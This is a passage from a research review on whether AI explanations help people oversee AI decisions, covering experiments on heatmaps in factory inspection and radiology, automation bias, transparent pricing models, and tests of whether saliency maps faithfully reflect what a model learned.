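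*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out the conditions for complementary performance mathematically. According to its formula for team accuracy, the team beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's answers than they spoil. If the person always keeps an answer that matches the AI's, they can correct or spoil answers only when they and the AI disagree.

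Suppose a loan officer and a model are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the officer is right in 16% of cases, and only the model is right in another 16%. If the officer is equally good at settling both kinds of disagreement, she will improve on the model by settling more than half of them correctly. If the model is right 95% of the time, only the officer is right in 4% of cases and only the model is right in 19%, so she must settle about 83% of the disagreements correctly just to match the model. An explanation improves the team's decisions only if it helps the officer judge who is right when she and the model disagree. If it pushes her towards the model in every disagreement, it just makes the team's decisions more like the model's.

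Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical cases and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI discourages people from correcting it. They also found that a team could achieve complementary performance despite some automation bias if the person and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found an effect in the same direction as Vaccaro and colleagues did. Its AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the analysis with little human involvement. As of October 2026, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This deficit is larger than the one Vaccaro and colleagues found, perhaps because AI systems now outperform people on more tasks. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and an automated process may select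 and read studies differently, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

These averages do not show that organisations should remove people from decisions. The law or professional ethics may require a person to decide, in which case the relevant result is the improvement over people working alone. The evidence also comes mostly from one kind of work, since about 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected were from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either partner alone. That gain was not statistically significant, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results show little about other ways to divide the work.

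### Factory inspection and medical scans

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from two experiments with professionals who look for small faults in images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave all participants the same AI score for each image and randomly chose about half the participants to see a heatmap as well. The heatmaps were the only difference between the groups.

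The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory, with all the available workers from one shift. Each had 35 minutes to check 200 images of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. They also saw a reference image of a faultless product, as they would in their normal work. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue).

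Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a fault and on images without one. When faults are rare, this prevents someone from getting a high score by calling every product faultless.

| Result | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heatmap | X-rays: score only | X-rays: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
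| Correct AI advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers who saw heatmaps followed more of the correct advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, as supporters of XAI hope. They found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for workers who saw only the score, and took no longer over each image. Senoner and colleagues emphasise that the median error rate fell to a fifth of its level without heatmaps. The average error rate fell less, from 11.4% to 3.7%, which is still a large improvement.

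The radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the correct advice than those without, but overruled a smaller share of the wrong advice. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms on healthy lungs. This is useful because a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests. Bansal and colleagues also found that people given explanations accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice. But the radiologists had more to gain from accepting correct advice, because they had been rejecting over a quarter of it.

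In both experiments, teams with heatmaps scored slightly higher on average than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. Neither experiment included a group without AI, so we can't tell whether the teams also did better than the professionals would have done by themselves.

A study of brain scans also found that professionals rejected too much good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person examined every scan in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic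 Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 participants were radiologists, the other 75 were non-specialist doctors or trainees, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

The annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved diagnoses, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. When the advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (1.49 to 2.28). For a doctor who would otherwise be right on 80% of scans, this means an increase to about 88%. However, this figure doesn't show how much the annotations added overall, because it combines their effect with that of the prediction, like Haag's comparison with no help, and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. The annotated advice did not save a significant amount of time.

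Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice harmed diagnoses more than following wrong advice. One likely reason is that there was much more correct advice than wrong advice. If an AI is right on 40 scans out of 50, a doctor who rejects a quarter of its correct advice gets ten scans wrong, the same number as a doctor who accepts all its wrong advice. If the AI were right only half the time, accepting all its advice would be much more dangerous.

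Doctors may often reject good advice from an AI. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which over 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis from heart recordings or from images such as knee scans and spinal X-rays, then saw the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and rejecting good advice was more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice.

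### What the successful tasks have in common

In the factory and on the scans, the answer was often visible in the image. If a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, a worker can compare it with the reference image and see within seconds whether a component is missing. By contrast, a loan officer can check whether a late payment cited in an explanation occurred, but nothing in the file directly shows whether the applicant will repay.

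The explanations also made searching easier. A bleed can be a small mark on a large scan, and a worker with 200 images to check in 35 minutes has about ten seconds for each. Bansal's participants could easily read an entire beer review, so highlighting a few words saved them little effort and may have distracted them from the rest.

Professional knowledge probably helped people judge what the heatmap pointed to, but they may not need to be specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an X-ray study whose researchers suggested that emergency and internal medicine doctors might benefit most. These doctors know what disease looks like but have less practice at finding it on a scan. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, team performance did not differ significantly by type of participant.

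The participants had room to improve by following the AI more. Among those who saw only a score, the factory workers' balanced accuracy was seven points below the AI's, and the radiologists' was three points below. Only the factory experiment clearly shows that heatmaps also helped people reject wrong advice.

Explanations do not always help when the answer is visible. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 in which clinicians, who also judged images, performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. None of these experiments varied the visibility of the answer, the effort of searching and the participants' expertise separately, so we don't know which matters most.

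### How good the evidence is

Few XAI researchers test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. The team read these papers and found that 128 of them, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

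This count is almost certainly too low. The search included phrases such as "human evaluation", "user test" and "user feedback", but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. It would have missed the abstract by Bansal and colleagues, which mentions "user studies", even though they tested 1,626 people. Also, many of the 18,254 papers may use XAI to study data or debug models rather than to help people make decisions.

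Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested a method with users. The proportion depends on which papers one counts, but by either count most researchers propose explanation methods without checking whether they help anyone. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls seeing many papers on new methods at leading conferences in 2023, but far fewer on their practical effects.

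Even papers that test people may not test what matters. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to test systems meant for doctors or pilots. Others asked only whether people thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

Haag had the same problem finding usable experiments. He excluded 101 articles because they did not measure how well people performed a task, and another 82 because they had no suitable comparison group. His estimate of 0.09 is therefore based on a small part of the literature.

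Laboratory results may also not carry over to everyday work. The factory experiment copied a real job closely, but the participants in the brain-scan study were not treating patients or dealing with interruptions. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a study of software that flags scans with possible bleeding in the skull. The software did not make radiologists more accurate or help them finish their reports sooner, even though they were better than the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations usually do best in that situation. The study did not test explanations, but it shows that even the benefit of the AI's advice, which is larger than the benefit of explanations, can disappear in practice.

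## Do explanations help a person catch the AI's mistakes?

An overseer who approves everything does as well as one who checks carefully, except when the AI is wrong. The most direct test of oversight is therefore error recovery, or how often the person catches the AI's mistakes. Error recovery can fall even when overall accuracy holds steady or rises. Explanations had this effect in Bansal's experiments and among Senoner's radiologists.

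Professionals have also followed faulty aids, as Skitka's students did. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early studies in which wrong advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in simulated flights and radiologists to miss cancers. Yet some experiments on explanations include no errors for people to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct diagnostic advice, so the best strategy was to accept all of it.

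### A classifier that looked for snow

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a model's faults comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

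The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. The classifier had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

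| Students' answers | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The flaw was also crude, and the students' training had prepared them to spot it. Still, even the students who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations had other theories too, and they were much more certain afterwards.

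In a larger test in the same paper, crowdworkers who were not machine learning experts compared explanations from two versions of the classifier that used words such as "Posting" to tell atheist discussions from Christian ones. The original was right on 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of religious web pages collected elsewhere. The second version, which Ribeiro and colleagues had trained after removing many misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Participants who saw explanations were good at picking the second version, which anyone going by test accuracy would have rejected. Other crowdworkers then marked words that the original should ignore. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the retrained versions did much better on the web pages.

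These participants were auditing a model, not deciding whether to accept its answer in a particular case. Knowing about the snow would have helped little with that decision. The ten photographs showed equal numbers of wolves and huskies, so the classifier must have answered "wolf" five times, four of them correctly. All five answers depended on the snowy background, so a student who rejected every answer based on snow would have corrected one mistake and overturned four correct answers. To find that mistake, the student would have had to look at the animals themselves.

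### A transparent model and an odd apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people notice errors in single cases, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from an interpretable model, which multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw those amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment. All participants could see all eight features of each apartment.

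People who saw the amounts were looking at the model itself, so the explanation was undoubtedly accurate. If transparency helps people catch errors, it should have helped here.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then estimated prices for twelve more. For each of these, participants with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

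People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Everyone would have done better on these apartments by copying the model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the United States, produced the same results.

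The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with the model's help estimated its price less accurately than people without it. Among those with the model, people who could see its workings did worse than those who could not. Although the model improved estimates for ordinary apartments, it made them worse for this one, where human oversight was most needed.

All the participants were laypeople, the model was a simple sum, and the result is based on very few apartments. Even so, it shows that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still fail to notice when that output is badly wrong.

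### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals may be no better at catching the AI's mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

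Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a systematically biased one. The explanations marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the advice changed this as follows:

| Source of the advice | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
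|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations undid about a fifth of the damage from the biased model, but this difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study rules out full protection, but the true effect could be anything from a small additional harm to a benefit that makes up for more than half of the damage.

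The explanations showed the bias. In patients over 80, for instance, they highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A coloured patch over the ribs could mean that the model is relying on bone density, but someone unfamiliar with such heatmaps might assume that it is relying on the lung behind them.

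The students in the snow experiment had advantages over the clinicians. They knew about machine learning, saw ten explanations of the same faulty classifier, and had to say how they thought it worked. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and only half of the AI predictions they saw came from the biased model. Any of these differences could explain why only the students spotted the flaw.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

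Researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to help people catch errors. One theory is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study suggesting that people often assume an explainable AI is trustworthy. The empty explanations in Eiband's nutrition app may have worked this way. If the theory is right, explanations should increase how often people follow both correct and incorrect advice by about the same amount.

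*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, using 240 participants who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had set the correct answers. Half of the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

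With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without, a small drop that could easily be due to chance. Their decisions were more accurate overall, but only because most of the advice was right. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. However, the estimate for wrong advice is uncertain enough that explanations could have modestly increased or decreased how often people overrode it.

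In the same experiment, the AI also assessed each car separately from its photographs and from its specifications, and half of the participants saw these two assessments. The researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Even so, participants followed the overall advice more often when the assessments agreed, mistaking agreement for evidence that the advice was right. Disagreement did not change their behavior. Across all the listings, participants who saw the separate assessments overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not, a statistically significant difference.

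In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified twelve cars as worth more or less than $15,000 with help from an AI. About half also saw SHAP explanations of the AI's answers. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right on only half of the cars. Participants switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times each, and from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times.

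After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result. Those who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and both of these ratings were associated with more harmful switches. In the researchers' statistical model, the indirect link between transparency and harmful switches through these two ratings was 0.43. A direct link of −0.26 partly offset this, leaving an overall link of 0.17. The overall link between transparency and helpful switches was also 0.17. People who found the AI transparent therefore seem to have followed more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong, as the theory predicts.

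The responsibility rating adds another possible cause to the theory. A loan officer might check less carefully because a model that gives reasons seems to be the one making the decision, even if the officer does not think it especially competent.

The experiment by Matschak and colleagues gives only weak evidence that explanations cause harmful switches. They randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, so someone who had already followed the AI a lot might have rated it as clear and competent afterwards to justify doing so. The correlation between being shown explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, below the level of about 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues is better evidence for the theory, because it compares what people did with and without explanations.

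### Attention and overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest instead that they got these results because the model's numbers distracted people from the apartment. If so, people could miss an odd case without trusting the model any more than usual, and pointing out the oddity should solve the problem.

This fits the results better than the idea that transparency made the model seem competent. If it had, people should also have followed the transparent model more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but their estimates were equally close to both models' predictions.

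In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew they would get any help. When they later saw the model's predictions, those who could see its workings corrected the errors as well as those who could not. Pricing an apartment themselves may have made them notice its strange layout. Giving an answer before seeing the AI's is a simple form of cognitive forcing.

Another possibility is that people in the first two experiments were influenced by their own guesses of what the model would predict. Those who saw its workings guessed accurately, so they had in mind a price that was too high for the odd apartment. Those who could not see the workings seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower than its actual prediction and happened to be closer to a sensible price.

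The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these possibilities. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and half of them saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again did worse on the odd apartments, so having to guess the prediction could not fully explain the earlier results. With the warning, people moved further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing its workings no longer made a significant difference.

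Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the problem "information overload", which seems a strong term for the few numbers in a two-feature model. People may have focused on the arithmetic and paid less attention to the apartment. But the eight-feature model with visible workings led to the worst estimates in the first two experiments, which fits the idea that showing more numbers does more harm.

More information does not always make people less accurate, though. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the people who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments had the most to read and were the most accurate, at 66.9%. They had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, which may have given them time to take in the extra information. They still did not catch more of the AI's errors.

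### Checking a maze and checking a risk score

People may also ignore an explanation because checking it is not worth the effort. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI, and that most current explanations take too much effort to verify. If they are right, people who over-rely on an AI are not necessarily careless or overawed, and they should catch more errors when an explanation makes checking easier or when they have more to gain from being right.

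A closely related theory is that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could check a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation. The two theories differ about what happens when a check is possible but inconclusive. Paying people to check would help if effort were the only obstacle, but it would help much less if even a careful check could not show whether the answer was right.

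Suppose an AI claims that a large maze has a way out, and draws the route. A person can trace the route in a few seconds. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the claim is true; otherwise, the route is wrong. The person does not need to trust the AI or know how it found the route. Without the drawing, they would have to solve the maze themselves, which might take several minutes.

A bank's model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.70, with SHAP shares of 0.20 for low income and 0.30 for missed payments. The shares add up whether or not the applicant would repay, so checking the sum can't show whether the prediction is right. Checking the income and missed payments against the file could expose a wrong entry. But if the facts are correct and the model has given them too much weight, the explanation won't show that error.

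A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *t* be the time each check takes, *e* the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and *q* the chance that a check exposes an error when there is one. Then

**time spent per error caught = t / (e × q)**

As an invented example, suppose that both AI systems are wrong one time in five. If following the route takes five seconds and always exposes an error, catching each error takes 25 seconds of checking. If reading the loan file takes ten minutes and exposes one error in four, catching each error takes the officer 200 minutes. If both systems improve to one error in twenty, the times rise to 100 seconds for the route and more than 13 hours for the loan files. An officer who stops checking a good model may be using their time sensibly, unless a bad decision would do more harm than the time saved is worth.

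The route helps by reducing *t* from minutes to seconds. Feature weights can also help by showing the officer which entries to compare with the rest of the file, but this catches only errors that the file can reveal.

The experiments described so far mostly fit the idea that verification matters. The factory workers who caught more errors with heatmaps had a reference picture to check against. Nobody could confirm the value of a used car from a list of weights or a paragraph of reasons. The radiologists are harder to classify, because a lesion may be visible on an X-ray but difficult to tell from healthy tissue. The experiments also differed in their participants and many other ways, so they are not a controlled test of either theory.

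### What the person already knows

When nobody can verify an answer directly, a person has to judge it by what they already know. Chen and colleagues point out that feature-based explanations show how the model makes its decision, while an overseer also needs to know how the decision should be made. An officer who sees that low income has a share of 0.20 can spot a mistake only if they have some idea of how much income should count.

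They studied this by asking 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes from personal data and classifying short biographies, with help from an AI. The participants used what the researchers call intuition, meaning beliefs and rules of thumb drawn from knowledge or experience, and it led them to override the AI in three ways:

- Some already felt sure of a different answer.
- Some thought that the explanation relied on the wrong features or used them badly.
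- Some suspected that the AI could not handle that sort of case.

If intuition is what matters, an explanation should help when it gives people something to compare with their own judgement, and do little when it doesn't or when it interrupts that judgement. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions compared with working alone, and led them to follow wrong predictions. Example-based explanations reduced over-reliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone.

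The example-based version showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Participants could still form an opinion in their usual way, and the examples gave them more to base it on. They could also see when the AI had been wrong about a similar case. This is evidence of the AI's reliability, so the benefit may not have come only from learning its reasons.

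The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which examples did worse than feature-based explanations at helping people rely on an AI appropriately, and Haag's meta-analysis found no clear average benefit from examples. The study is better evidence of how people come to reject an AI's answer than of which type of explanation to use.

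Experience seems to affect whether people look further. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare staff in which less experienced caseworkers stayed closer to an algorithm's risk scores, while senior ones did more of their own screening. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study had plenty of medical knowledge, and explanations still did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. Most people who price apartments probably know that one bedroom does not need three bathrooms, yet some used that knowledge only after a warning. Intuition can help only if the person notices something to apply it to and understands what the explanation shows.

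### Errors caught and right answers spoiled

Catching the AI's mistakes is of little use if the person also rejects too many of its correct answers. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those cases. All four groups were between 62% and 67% accurate, while always accepting the AI's advice would have given 75% accuracy.

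In-Mind argues that the more pressing problem with today's accurate systems is that people override them when they are right. It suggests that someone responsible for a decision wants to contribute something and feels uneasy just approving what the AI says. An explanation might reduce these overrides by giving the person a good reason to accept a correct answer, or increase them by supplying a detail to object to.

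On ordinary apartments, people would have done best by copying the model, but on unusual ones they did better without it. This makes it hard to say how vigilant an overseer should be. Telling people to be more trusting or more sceptical would have helped with one kind of apartment and hurt with the other, so they needed to know which kind they were looking at.

### Using explanations to find out where a model will fail

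Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they invented an apartment with too many bathrooms, predicting that the model would price it badly. They note that this weak point would have been harder to find in an opaque model. However, the same numbers distracted participants from the bad price.

An auditor could turn such a discovery into a warning. Software that estimates apartment prices could flag any home with more bathrooms than bedrooms. If a bank's auditor notices that the model relies heavily on how long applicants have been with their current employer, the bank could alert officers whenever that employer has recently changed owners. The officer would then know that the case was unusual without having to work it out from a list of weights.

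An explanation helps catch a mistake only if somebody recognises the flaw it shows. Anyone can see snow in a photograph, and the researchers who read the apartment model knew how homes are priced. Post-hoc explanations have been much less successful at revealing flaws that nobody already suspected.

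## Is the explanation true of the model?

Software that explains a model's output can describe the model incorrectly. When it does, even an officer who studies the explanation carefully will look for errors in the wrong place.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what drove the model's output. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region that substantially influenced the output, and no others. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to the person reading it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation lists missed payments. The loan officer will probably accept this explanation, since missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. An explanation that named the postcode would look odd, but it would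 be faithful and much more useful.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) therefore treats faithfulness as a property of an explanation and a model together, meaning that the same heatmap could be true of one network and false of another.

### How researchers test for faithfulness

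Many researchers judge explanations by whether they look right. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, which found that one in three relied on anecdotes to evaluate them. Other researchers compare a heatmap with the region a person considers correct. This rewards plausibility, because if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlighted the boat would score better than one that correctly highlighted the water.

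A more direct test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. In the earlier loan example, SHAP gave missed payments a share of 0.30 and low income 0.20. Resetting missed payments lowers the risk by 0.40 and resetting income lowers it by 0.30, so the explanation ranks the two features correctly.

This is harder with images because, as with occlusion, the result depends on what covers the missing pixels. A grey patch may change the output just because the network was never trained on one. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the result also depends on whether the tester tracks the network's confidence in its predicted label or in the correct one. Rawal and colleagues point out that a tester could even choose alterations that guarantee LIME or SHAP a perfect score.

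### Heatmaps from a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test heatmaps without knowing what the correct one looks like. They replaced a trained image network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They worked back from the layers nearest the output towards the input, redrawing the heatmaps at each stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so if its heatmap looks the same as before, the heatmap cannot have been showing what the network had learned about birds.

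Heatmaps from simple gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, stayed the same no matter how many layers were scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM also failed the test. It is a sharper version of Grad-CAM that gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so the detail that makes it attractive appears to depend little on what the network has learned.

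Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. The outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the label changed almost at once. A viewer could easily have missed this change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Yet for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If a heatmap of a brain scan looked the same after a network had learned from random diagnoses, no one could use it to learn how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

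The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in an image without a trained model. Such a heatmap seems convincing because people often expect a network to rely on the edges of an object.

Two groups of researchers have questioned these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that most test images showed a single central object. Even an untrained network may respond more to the object than to the background, so similar heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network could both be correct. They built new tasks in which the network had to ignore part of the image, for example by labelling a pair of photographs "espresso" whether or not there was a baboon beside the coffee. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs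 for an untrained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test rewards noise. A heatmap made of random dots changes completely each time, so it gets an excellent score while explaining nothing. Conversely, parts of a faithful heatmap can stay the same when only the later layers are scrambled. If the intact early layers never respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation did substantially better than simple gradients, which reverses the 2018 ranking.

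Neither group defends heatmaps that do not depend on the model, but their evidence shows that the randomisation test cannot rank methods and that a method may fail it for other reasons. The test therefore works best as a first check, and researchers now seem to use it that way. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers to check whether its heatmaps depend on what the networks learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls for researchers to report at least one randomisation test, along with separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

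### Flaws that nobody suspects

An explanation method can pass these tests and still fail to reveal a flaw. The students who noticed that a classifier relied on snow had favourable conditions, because the snow was visible in the photographs they were shown. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people do not know what to look for.

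In one study, researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in the training images. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one category. Adding it to a new image made the flawed networks switch to that category more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for networks without the flaw.

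When the researchers chose X-rays that carried the tag, heatmaps from the flawed network usually highlighted it. The methods did poorly with the blurred background, even on X-rays that had it. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps had nothing suspicious to highlight, so an auditor who checked only ordinary cases could have approved the network. For three of the four heatmap methods, the flawed and sound networks for hand X-rays produced noticeably different heatmaps of these ordinary cases, but an auditor normally has no sound version of the network for comparison.

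The heatmaps also raised false alarms. On X-rays with the tag, they often highlighted it even for the networks that did not rely on it, so an auditor might reject a good model.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The table gives the median answers:

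| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a network depends on an idea the tester defined in advance, such as stripes. They were the only explanations that led people to reject the flawed model, and only when people had received a warning.

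The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned, which may be slightly harsh. Among these people, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they seem to have given people some reason to doubt the flawed model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and that rating would not stop a hospital from installing the model.

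*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well all types do this. Even if a difference is measurable, a person still has to notice it and understand what it means.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

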